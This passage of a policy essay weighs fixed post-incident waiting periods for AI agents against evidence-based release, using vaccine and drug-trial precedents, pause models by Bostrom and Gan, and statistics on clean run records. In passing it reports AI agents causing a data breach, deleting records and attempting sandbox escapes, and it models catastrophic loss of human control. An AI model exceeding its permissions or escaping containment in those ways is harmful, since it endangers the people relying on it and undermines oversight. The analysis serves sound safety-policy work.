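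Burn-in through use is different because the system or the people around it improve. Staff learn which tasks to keep away from the agent, and a failure at one firm reveals a setting that every firm can correct. The hospitals would inherit part of this improvement, for instance through better instructions. But the improvement comes from running the agent, so an idle month adds nothing to it. Engineers can continue deliberate repairs while the agent is idle, which is a separate reason to wait.

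The argument holds only if the danger falls over time even when nobody uses the system. With AI, this could happen as stolen passwords expire, other companies patch the flaws that an agent exploited, and attackers lose interest. These changes would lower the danger from outside the system but would do little about a fault inside it. Time can also raise the danger, because the firms' own software changes while the agent is switched off and staff forget how to supervise it.

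Even if the hazard does not decline, waiting gives damage from earlier runs time to come to light. An agent that altered a payroll file on 1 March may cause no visible trouble until the end of the quarter. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach of 19 June by 12 August, 54 days later, and in July Anthropic disclosed an incident from April. If the hospitals wait until 30 May, they can learn about some of this damage before they sign anything, even if the agent has been off the whole time.

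The delay before harm surfaces supports a fixed observation period better than the aftershock comparison does. The period's length would depend on that delay, which people can measure from past cases. Medicines regulators already set waiting periods this way.

### Vaccines and first-in-human trials

In October 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on authorising COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use. Before authorising a vaccine, the agency wanted trial participants to have a median of at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, which meant that up to half could have less. The version of the guidance in FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021) is marked as nonbinding.

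Two FDA officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explain the choice of a two-month window in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They write that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of the injection, and the remaining weeks give doctors time to notice and assess them. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines Based On Adverse Events* cites Moncef Slaoui, the chief scientist of the US vaccine programme, as saying that an FDA analysis had placed 90 percent of such reactions in the first 42 days.

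The same evidence could support other lengths. Krause and Gruber note that the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up before it fully licenses a vaccine, and that a draft from the World Health Organization asked for three months of data on whether the vaccine still worked. The FDA settled on two months because of the pandemic, the long record of earlier vaccines and the large benefit it would require a vaccine to show. One of the agency's outside advisers asked at a meeting, "Isn't two months a little short?", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, had already conceded that the rule was "not perfect" and said that this was why monitoring would continue after authorisation (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

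The two months of vaccine follow-up start with an injection. If the manufacturers had kept the vials in a freezer for those two months, nobody would have learned anything about side effects. Similarly, if an AI system is withdrawn during its observation period, observers can learn only from its past runs.

The number of people observed matters separately from how long they are observed. The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*, from December 2020, warns that use by large numbers of people might reveal rarer or more serious reactions that had not appeared among the nearly 44,000 trial participants, about 21,700 of whom had received the vaccine. If a reaction affects one person in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one case in a group of 21,700 is about 20 percent. If the reaction starts within six weeks, raising that chance would take a larger trial, because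 following the same people for four months instead of two would hardly change it.

First-in-human drug trials face the opposite problem of how to expose as few people as possible during the delay. In 2006, researchers in London gave TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, to six healthy volunteers in quick succession. *TGN1412* reports that all six began having severe reactions within minutes of the first infusion. They all survived after intensive care.

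The regulator's inquiry blamed the drug, not the design of the study. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, disagrees. He argues in the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* that giving the drug to one volunteer at a time could have reduced the number harmed.

Trials now often stagger the doses. One participant, the sentinel, receives the drug first, and the others wait. *TRUE-1*, the plan for a trial of a snakebite treatment in Kenya, has the remaining seven participants in one group wait at least 24 hours after the sentinel. In two later groups they wait 72 hours. An independent safety board has to review the data before participants move on to repeated doses.

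Researchers choose the interval based on what they know about how long reactions take to appear. *Translating stem cell research to the clinic* advises using animal data and any earlier experience in people to set an interval long enough to catch both immediate and slightly later reactions. The paper also advises considering how long the product stays active in the body.

Staggering avoids the problem of the idle month because one person's exposure continues while everyone else waits. An AI regulator could do the same by letting one hospital start in April and holding back the other nine. Those nine would then learn from real use with patients' records, which the freight company could not provide.

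Trying something on one person or at one site first works best against harm that is common and quick. The drug TGN1412 injured everyone who received it, so giving it to one volunteer would have been enough to reveal the danger. A single hospital that runs the agent 50 times a day makes 4,500 runs in 90 days, which gives it a 1.5 percent chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 300,000 runs. The other nine hospitals would almost certainly see a clean result and start using the agent with the fault still in place.

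Harm that develops slowly can also appear after the interval ends. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes a trial in Rennes, France, in which a volunteer died in 2016. He had taken the drug daily for several days before he fell ill, so watching a sentinel for 24 hours after one dose would have given no warning. In 2007, after the London case, European regulators issued guidance on first trials in people, and they revised it after the death in Rennes.

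### How soon AI failures appear

Known AI failures have surfaced anywhere from hours to many months after release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Of the systems mentioned earlier, Microsoft's Tay lasted 16 hours and Meta's Galactica lasted three days. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Ten days later, it capped the length of conversations because long ones made the chatbot erratic.

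These cases all involve common faults in products with very large audiences, so a few days of use gave people an enormous number of chances to notice something wrong. Their early discovery therefore doesn't show that the first days are the most dangerous. The April update probably flattered people about as often on its third day as on its first. Its failure rate in a second month can't be known, because OpenAI had withdrawn it by then.

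Unlike harm that comes soon after an event, harm from a long relationship with a chatbot can take months to build up. According to a lawsuit by his parents, a 16-year-old in California began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and died by suicide in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a Florida lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a mother says her 14-year-old son died about ten months after he first used its chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

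OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A 90-day observation period starting at release would have ended in August, before the boy in California started using ChatGPT. For this kind of harm, observation should start with each person's first conversation, as it starts with each person's injection in a vaccine trial. Counting from release mixes new users with people who have used the product for a year. Under a better rule, the developer would follow a group of frequent users for many months.

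All these examples concern the time from a release to a failure, but the argument for waiting after an incident depends on the time from one failure to the next. None of the incident investigations or proposed waits described so far includes a measured hazard curve for AI systems after an incident. The closest is the curve from Clymer and colleagues, which is simulated.

OpenAI's 2026 incidents can look like the start of such a curve, with a cluster followed by a decline. Four of those described earlier happened between May and mid-July. The next one in the company's main account came on 20 September, 69 days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

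Three other explanations fit equally well. OpenAI cut back the use of its most capable agents after July, so there were fewer runs in which an incident could occur. It also repaired its research environments. And it found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, which added an incident to the months before the breach but could not add one to the months after. The published reports don't include the run counts needed to separate these effects.

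In the mining research, fitting a curve required enough tremors and consistent measurement. Vallejos and McKinnon kept only sequences with at least ten tremors. Tierney and Morkel first checked that each mine's sensors had stayed equally sensitive over the years they studied, because a more sensitive network would have recorded more tremors even if the rock had not changed. OpenAI widened its monitoring substantially in August, so its counts from before and after that month are not comparable.

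Severe events may be too rare to count. One mine that Tierney and Morkel studied had only four tremors above magnitude 1 in three and a half years, so they also counted smaller ones, assuming that small and large tremors occur in a stable proportion. AI developers could similarly count blocked attempts to leave a sandbox, which are more frequent than successful escapes. The same assumption would be risky for AI, because a new model may make fewer attempts and succeed at more of them.

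Developers probably already have much of the data needed to test whether danger is greatest soon after an incident. If OpenAI gave an outside examiner the date of each attempt, the number of runs each day and the monitor version in use, the examiner could calculate the failures per million runs for each week after an incident. If the rate were the same in week 12 as in week 1, a 90-day wait would need some other justification.

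## The argument that waiting buys time for repair, and what waiting costs

The other main argument for waiting is that people can use the time to find the cause of a failure and protect against the next one. This applies even if the danger doesn't fade on its own. In the earlier example, the ten hospitals faced a 14 percent chance of at least one failure in their first 90 days. That chance drops to 1.5 percent if engineers use the 90-day observation period to make the fault ten times rarer, but stays at 14 percent if they spend it on other work.

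The argument therefore depends on what people do during the wait. OpenAI missed the gap behind the September incident in its summer repairs, but found several more within days when it deliberately searched for weaknesses afterwards. The argument also depends on whether people would have done the same work without a wait, since engineers can repair an agent while hospitals are already using it.

### Bostrom's short pause

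Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that a pause does the most good just after a powerful AI system is built. His model has two main phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term he deliberately leaves loose). During this phase, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which design will matter. Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between that point and large-scale deployment. Researchers then have the real system, so they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Progress slows as they solve the easiest problems and move on to harder ones.

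Bostrom divides Phase 2 into four parts, and his scenarios use these numbers:

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | 0.3 years (3.6 months) | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% |

Each percentage applies to the risk that remains. If the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, it falls to 20 × 0.3^0.3, or about 13.9 percent, by the end of Phase 2a, and to 10.5 percent a year later. Five more years at the 5 percent rate lower it only to 8.1 percent. A 90-day wait would fit inside Phase 2a and lower the risk to about 14.9 percent.

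Bostrom then looks for the point in a pause at which the gain in safety no longer outweighs the harm from further delay. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for scenarios in which safety improves by 5 percent a year in Phases 1 and 2c.

| When AGI becomes available | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
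| In 5 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | No pause | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the answers are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. So the model shows only that stopping at 3.6 months is often best if researchers learn very quickly until then and more slowly afterwards. It can't show that about three months is the right length, and nobody has measured how long such a burst of learning lasts for any AI system.

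The results also depend on whose interests count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing, and that a failed one would kill everyone. If x is the risk of failure, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best for future generations if delay lowers the risk of extinction.

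Bostrom's argument gives little support to long waits on today's weaker systems. When the length of Phase 1 can also vary, the best plan in his model is often to hurry through it. With AGI five years away and an initial risk of 20 percent, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 altogether and then pause for 1.3 years, which puts the launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise be available. A narrower idea does apply to an incident like the freight agent's, which is that engineers probably learn fastest when they first have the failed system and its records to study.

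Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. This is a serious worry for an automatic rule, which might impose several 90-day waits on fairly harmless systems before a dangerous one appears. Poor rules may produce paperwork that takes staff away from safety work. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects if the rule exempts national security. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban. He thinks a leading developer that voluntarily gives up part of its lead runs fewer of these risks, because its pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

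### When a pause lowers total risk

Gan derives a condition for when a pause in AI development lowers the total chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The condition has three quantities:

- w is the current hazard, the monthly danger of operating the existing system while development stands still.
- A is the remaining cumulative hazard, all the danger still ahead if development continues without a pause.
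- m is the monthly learning rate, roughly the fraction by which a month of safety work lowers every later hazard.

Consider a short pause of d months. It keeps the existing system in operation for d months longer, which adds about w × d of hazard. Meanwhile, safety work lowers all the hazard still ahead by a fraction of about m × d, which removes m × d × A. The pause lowers the total if it removes more than it adds. Dividing both sides by d leaves

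m × A > w.

In a longer pause, the danger of the existing system shrinks as people learn, so the pause adds w(1 − e^(−md))/m instead of w × d. The hazard still ahead falls from A to A × e^(−md). Combining the two gives a net saving of

[(1 − e^(−md))/m] × (mA − w).

The part in square brackets is positive for any length of pause, so whether the pause helps depends only on whether mA exceeds w. It also grows with d, so a pause that helps for two weeks helps more over three months and more again over a year. A regulator can therefore use the condition to decide whether to pause, but not for how long. A limit on the length has to come from drawbacks that the condition leaves out, such as losing ground to rivals.

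The derivation assumes that, after waiting, the developer follows the same path at the same pace. It also assumes that the danger ends once development is complete, for example because very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. A month of waiting therefore counts as an extra month of danger. If the danger continues after completion, late pauses look better, because the knowledge people gain also makes that later period safer.

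### A year, three months and two weeks

Gan applies the condition to a scenario that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so A is 1.386. The first system is fairly safe, with w at 0.00235 a month. The learning rate m is 0.0861, so a month of safety work removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3 percent, of all later hazard. At the start, mA is 0.119, about 50 times w, so a pause is clearly worthwhile.

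The cumulative hazard with a pause of d months at the start is

H = w(1 − e^(−md))/m + A × e^(−md).

For 12 months, this is 0.018 + 0.493 = 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40 percent. For three months it is 0.006 + 1.071 = 1.077, or about 66 percent. For two weeks it is 0.001 + 1.332 = 1.333, or about 74 percent. So a full-year pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, a pause of about 90 days by 9, and a two-week pause like the one OpenAI took in August by little more than one.

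What the developer does with its computing power during the pause matters as much as the length. Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power, because people also learn by studying systems already in use. If the developer devotes all its computing power to customers, learning therefore runs at half its usual speed. If it moves the power it had used for improving capabilities into safety research, learning runs about 2.16 times as fast. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following chances of catastrophe:

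| During the pause | Two weeks | Three months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 75.0% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| All computing power serves customers | 74.3% | 70.6% | 57.2% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 73.6% | 65.9% | 40.0% |
| Capability research gives way to safety research | 72.0% | 55.0% | 14.8% |

In this scenario, a developer achieves slightly more in three months of intensive safety research than in a year of serving customers. A rule that fixes the number of days but lets the developer choose what work to do could therefore produce very different results from one incident to the next.

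These numbers rest on judgments, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard AI will be to align. In that example, the 40 percent is the risk under a system of outside assessors and limits on each company's risk. Gan chose to represent that system as a 12-month pause and set the learning rate so that the pause would produce 40 percent. The formula therefore can't confirm that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, and its results for shorter pauses depend on the same choice.

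Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed is 10 percent and learning is as fast as Gan assumes, a three-month pause at the start lowers it to about 7.9 percent. The proportional reduction is similar, but the same pause prevents two percentage points of risk instead of nine, and its other drawbacks are the same.

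### A pause that comes too late

The case for pausing early in the scenario doesn't depend much on the learning rate. Even if learning were 50 times slower than Gan assumes, a pause would still slightly lower the risk, because the first system is so safe to operate. Later, the existing system is more dangerous and less risk remains ahead, so pausing becomes less favorable. With ordinary safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile 15.9 months into the 18-month period.

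In Gan's equations, w is about 0.183 and A is about 0.661 at month 17. With the same learning rate, mA is 0.057, less than a third of w. A three-month pause would then raise the total risk from 75 to about 82 percent, because a very dangerous system would keep running while people learned too slowly.

This is a problem for a rule that starts after an incident, because if serious incidents become more common as systems become more dangerous, an observation period is more likely to begin when freezing use at its current level does the least good. A regulator could also restrict the system, which lowers w directly. At month 17, cutting the danger of the running system by about 70 percent would make the pause worthwhile again if people still learned at the same rate, but they might learn more slowly because they would have less use to study.

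The two models differ on whether later pauses are better in principle. In Gan's main scenario, learning is equally productive at every stage and everything people learn continues to protect later systems, so the best time to pause is the beginning. Bostrom expects much faster learning once researchers have the system that matters. Gan also tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of its results become outdated along the way. In that version, the best start for a 12-month pause with intensive safety research moves to month 9.2. A pause starting then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for one starting immediately, so pausing too early makes a fairly small difference.

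These models apply only in part to an observation period, because Gan's pause stops the development of more capable systems, while an observation period restricts deployment. If the developer keeps training a successor, its safety researchers gain no extra time, and the fall from 75 to 66 percent doesn't apply. The observation period could still help if it made the developer move staff and computing power to safety work, or if it kept the hospitals from using a faulty agent until someone had repaired it.

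### Rivals

The most common objection to waiting is that competitors won't wait. Leads at the frontier typically last about seven weeks on Epoch AI's index. A company that had to hold back a record-setting model for 90 days, or almost 13 weeks, could expect a competitor to pass it before wide release. It would also lose some customers permanently, because a hospital that has trained its staff on another company's agent has little reason to switch on 30 May.

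Firms waiting for a frozen product can instead run an open model, whose weights anyone can download. A regulator can't recall the copies that people already have. If the open model is almost as capable as the frozen product, the freeze may move much of the risk to systems that nobody is observing, though fewer firms will find the open model a useful substitute if it is far less capable.

Countries seem able to pause for longer than companies without losing their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capability by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American researchers discovered. Each 90-day halt would use up about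 a quarter of that year, though an observation period that let training continue would use up less.

The AI Futures Project also questions whether moving fast protects the lead. American companies are far from able to keep a determined government out of their computers, so China might steal a very capable model soon after it was built. Slowing development while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when the lead matters most.

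Over longer periods, even a rival that keeps its promises can become more of a threat. Another of Gan's papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a pause between two countries. It assumes that when the pause begins, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. After both have kept to the pause for 24 months, it would need only 5.7 months. This is more of a problem for long agreements than for a single 90-day wait, though frequent extensions could turn a short wait into a long one.

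Advocates of waiting reply that the rule should cover the whole industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and would all suffer from a catastrophe. Each company gets the full benefit of going faster but counts only part of the danger it adds. In the baseline scenario, the three complete a given course of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, the same development would take 69 months, and the risk would be 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts that limit, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

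These results concern a permanent limit on research and rely on many of the same judgments as Gan's pause scenario, so they don't show how well a shared 90-day wait would work. They do show why voluntary waits may be hard to sustain. The AI safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't solve this problem, because it provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

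An industry-wide wait penalizes every company for one company's failure. Suppose three developers sell similar agents and only one agent deletes a customer's records. If the rule freezes all three developers for 90 days, none gains customers at another's expense. But two of them lose sales over a fault their agents may not have, and all three now have a reason to persuade the regulator that the incident wasn't serious. A sensible compromise would be to extend the freeze only to other companies whose products share the suspected cause, such as the same database tool. The regulator could lift the freeze for any of those companies when tests rule the cause out.

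### Benefits that arrive late

People who would have used the system go without its benefits while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 15 million in 90 days, and Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to prevent many of those deaths. People who are old or seriously ill have the most to lose from delay because they may die before the launch, while young and healthy people risk less by waiting for a safer one.

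That argument applies to a system that would transform medicine, and few of the products that an observation period would freeze are likely to do that. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials before they reach many people. If the trials are what holds a treatment back, delaying an AI model by three months may delay the treatment by less than three months.

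For ordinary products, the loss depends heavily on whose use the rule restricts. Gan estimates how much value customers lose if a developer spends the first 7.5 months of the scenario only on safety research, then resumes development at its original pace and divides its computing power among research, safety work and customers. Customers lose 52 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over two years, but only 4.1 percent over five years, because the service is far larger by then and the early months are a small share of the total. Existing customers would lose less under an observation period, since they would keep the service they already have.

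The hospital example shows how a regulator might weigh such a loss. Suppose each run of the agent saves a member of staff ten minutes. Postponing the rollout from 1 April to 30 May means about 30,000 fewer runs at the ten hospitals, so the hospitals lose about 5,000 hours of staff time.

The benefit of the wait depends on when the developer would otherwise have repaired the agent. If the developer would not have repaired it without the wait, the hospitals would have about 0.6 failures on average in their first full year. A repair that makes the fault ten times rarer would prevent about 0.55 of them, so the wait is worthwhile if one failure loses a hospital more than about 9,000 hours of work. But if the developer would have finished the repair by 30 May anyway, the wait only protects the hospitals during those first 30,000 runs, in which they would have 0.1 failures on average. A failure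 would then have to lose a hospital about 50,000 hours or more for the wait to be worthwhile. The second case may be common, because a developer whose agent has deleted a customer's records has strong reasons of its own to repair it.

### Security fixes that arrive late

Waiting can also increase danger if it delays repairs. In the freight example, engineers could have a corrected database permission ready on 12 March. If the corrected agent counted as a new system under the rule and could not be released until 30 May, the 200 firms would use the faulty version for another 79 days. At 10,000 runs a day and one failure in 300,000 runs, the expected number of further failures would be 2.6, with a 93 percent chance of at least one.

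The exemption for repairs suggested earlier largely solves this problem. Hurried fixes sometimes break other things, so the developer could release the fix to only 20 firms for the first few days. That would briefly delay the repair for the other 180, but a mistake in it would affect only a tenth of the customers.

It is harder to decide what counts as a fix. A developer could include new abilities in an update and describe the whole package as a security improvement. Some changes both fix a problem and add abilities. For example, an agent that understands databases better may delete fewer records and also be able to take on more work. The AI Futures Project sees the same difficulty with safety research, which it thinks regulators can't reliably tell apart from capability research. It proposes making companies publish most of the work they count as safety research. A company that secretly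 used its safety research allowance to improve its products would then pay for the research and share the results with its competitors.

Publication would be a poor test for security fixes, because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. It also hinders research, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, because companies may avoid using their most advanced methods in work they must publish. A confidential check by an outside examiner seems more practical for fixes. The examiner could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and reject any update that adds a tool, a permission or a kind of work that the agent couldn't do on 1 March.

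An exemption for the frozen system doesn't help when that system is a source of fixes. A model unusually good at finding software flaws could be dangerous in the hands of attackers but very useful to the people who maintain hospitals' computers. Bostrom similarly notes that a pause could leave people exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped reduce. A rule could let a small group of defenders use the flaw-finding model during the wait, but some risk would remain because each additional user is another person from whom someone could steal access.

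### A faster restart

Chip production and data-centre construction continue during a pause, so a developer can restart with more computing power. In Gan's pause scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows by 41 percent during a three-month pause. If the developer then puts the same share of its computing power into research as before, it makes up most of the lost time. A three-month pause at the start of the 18-month path delays its end by about 1.1 months, and a 12-month pause delays it by 5.2 months.

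Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both worry about this effect. The AI Futures Project warns that a large stock of unused computing power could lead to very fast development once an international agreement breaks down. Bostrom adds that researchers may discover better methods during a pause, and that society will have had less experience with weaker systems when the stronger ones arrive.

Gan's calculations show that a pause can reduce risk even if development restarts faster afterward. Suppose safety research achieves nothing during a 12-month pause at the start, but computing power continues to grow. The developer then moves through the later, more dangerous stages more quickly and spends less time operating the systems in them, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the risk instead, because the system that stays in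 operation during the pause is already dangerous.

This result assumes that the danger of each step to a more capable system doesn't depend on how quickly the developer takes it, which is doubtful. A company that trains three new models in the time it used to spend on one has less time to test each, and its staff may still be investigating the last incident. If hurried steps are more dangerous, a fast restart could cancel some or all of the gains from the pause.

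One remedy is to limit the speed of the restart. After a three-month pause in Gan's scenario, a developer could return to its old pace by putting 35 percent of its computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent. It could use the rest for safety work or to serve customers. This seems to reduce the risk. In Gan's figures, the risk after a 12-month pause with intensive safety research is 15 percent if the developer returns to its old pace, and 20 percent if it puts its old share of computing power back into capability research, although the second pause also begins six weeks later.

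A freeze on deployment can cause a similar rush among customers. Suppose the freight agent's developer normally signs up five firms a week. By 30 May, about 65 new firms are waiting. If they all start that morning, use rises from 10,000 to 13,250 runs a day before anyone has seen how the repaired agent performs with new customers. Admitting ten firms a week would spread the increase over about seven weeks and let the developer stop admitting them if failures became more frequent.

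## A fixed date or release on evidence

A fixed interval, such as the 90-day rule, gives everyone a date to plan around. Release on evidence makes the date depend on what people learn, but someone has to judge when they have learned enough.

### The case for a date

A fixed date is easy to verify. The hospitals, the developer's rivals and a court would all agree on whether 90 days had passed, whereas under release on evidence they would have to trust whoever judged the tests. AI Futures Project makes this argument for rules based on measurable quantities, such as the share of computing power that a company spends on research. It thinks a well-run system of risk assessments would be better, but nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A fixed date doesn't show whether the developer complied during the freeze, though. Under either design, it would take an inspection to find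 out whether the developer had quietly signed up a 201st firm in April.

A fixed date also holds every firm to the same rule. AI Futures Project notes that a government can't use a uniform limit to punish a company it dislikes, and that bribery is easier to catch when a breach is unambiguous. A 90-day rule has this advantage when the wait ends, but less so when it begins, because an official may still have to decide whether the incident was severe enough to count. But a start-up whose only product is the frozen agent may run out of money during a wait that barely affects a large developer.

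A fixed date gives companies little reason to lobby officials, because the officials can't shorten the wait. AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to find their systems safe, and considers it difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. A fixed date also protects against endless extension. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this danger to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, with the people in charge thinking "not today" each time the launch date arrives. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but he worries that it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

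Finally, companies can agree on a date before anyone knows whom it will affect. In February, each developer in the example could imagine having its own product frozen or competing against the developer whose product was. By 2 March, the freight agent's developer would want a period of ten days, and its rivals would want a year. But even in advance, the leading developer knows that a capability trigger will probably affect it more than others. Legislators can also set a fixed period before anyone knows what a good test would look like. Bostrom thinks that allowing deployment only when a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that it could be hard to write precise enough criteria.

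These are good reasons to trust the process, but none of them implies that the agent is safer on day 90 than on day 1. They would support a period of 9 days or 900 days equally well. The length needs a separate justification, such as evidence that the hazard is falling or the time that repairs take.

### When the calendar and the facts diverge

If engineers repair the agent by 12 March, the remaining 79 days protect only against a mistaken diagnosis. That protection can matter, as OpenAI's incomplete repairs in August showed, but the rule requires the same 79 days however confident the engineers are about the cause.

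A developer that knows the release date also has less reason to hurry. If the repair would be expensive or the explanation embarrassing, the developer can wait until that date and release the agent with the cause still unknown.

If the product has few customers, the observation period can end with almost no new experience of the system, much as it would for a withdrawn agent.

Capability may also change faster than the rule. On Epoch AI's trend, the frontier rises by about 3.5 index points in 90 days. If the developer puts a newer model into the agent on 31 May, the record from March to May describes a product the developer no longer sells. The law's 90-day period can also become outdated. An agent that makes 100 runs a day makes 9,000 in 90 days. A later product might make that many in an hour, and a regulator could then learn as much in a morning as from three months of the earlier agent's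 runs.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every run has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05,

upper bound ≈ 3/n.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing the reliability of AI agents that work with computer networks, uses the statistical rule of three to decide how many runs to make. To claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1 percent of runs, the testers need a few hundred runs without damage in each setting.

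The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher will complete 30,000 runs without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the agent is safe, which would also depend on what people knew about the agent beforehand.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, and the number of days depends entirely on use:

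| Runs a day | Days to rule out 1 in 10,000 | Days to rule out 1 in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one hospital) | 600 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 300 | 9,000 |
| 500 (ten hospitals) | 60 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 900 |
| 10,000 (200 firms) | 3 | 90 |

The 200 firms can show in three days what one hospital would take about 20 months to show. For the fault in the example, which occurs once in 300,000 runs, a single hospital would need 49 years. The 200 firms would need 90 days, which matches the rule only by coincidence, because the numbers are invented. If the regulator restricted use to 20 firms, 90 clean days would rule out only fault rates above 1 in 30,000.

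A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high to accept, since an agent that runs 10,000 times a day would fail about once a day. According to AI Futures Project, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through observation alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, so engineers have to argue largely from the aircraft's design and tests of its parts. For AI, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolates from the queries most likely to do so to forecast how the risk will grow with far more use. This method needs many fewer runs, but it assumes that future queries will resemble past ones.

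Any failure during the wait raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by reinforcement learning, gives the number of runs needed to show with 90 percent confidence that a program fails at most 5 percent of the time: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. A single failure raises the 30,000 runs in the earlier calculation to about 47,000.

Restarting the count after each failure is reasonable if engineers have repaired the agent, because the old record describes a different version. If they have changed nothing, restarting makes the test meaningless, because an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs will eventually complete 30,000 in a row without a failure. This takes about 191,000 runs on average, or 191 days at 1,000 runs a day.

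An examiner who recalculates an ordinary bound every day and stops at the first good result makes a similar mistake. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that allows daily checks. They reason that developers can often repair or plan for known kinds of failure, so they estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind. A classical estimate illustrates the idea by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. Three such types in 30,000 runs suggest that about one run in 10,000 will show a new type.

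Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound that allows for chance and stays valid however often the examiner checks it. Testing can stop as soon as the bound falls below an agreed level. On real records of coding agents, their method gave tighter bounds than the classical method corrected for repeated checks. A regulator could use such a bound, instead of a fixed number of days, to decide when an observation period ends. The basic version assumes that the test tasks are sampled independently from the tasks customers will set. An extended version can correct for known differences between the two, but not for unnoticed ones.

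### Dependent runs

Thirty thousand runs may provide much less information than the formula implies. Suppose the agent fails only at hospitals that set up their databases in a certain way. Running it 30,000 times at one hospital with a different setup would not show whether it fails at the others. For this kind of fault, the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals. If all ten run the agent without trouble, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of hospitals with the problem is still about 26 percent.

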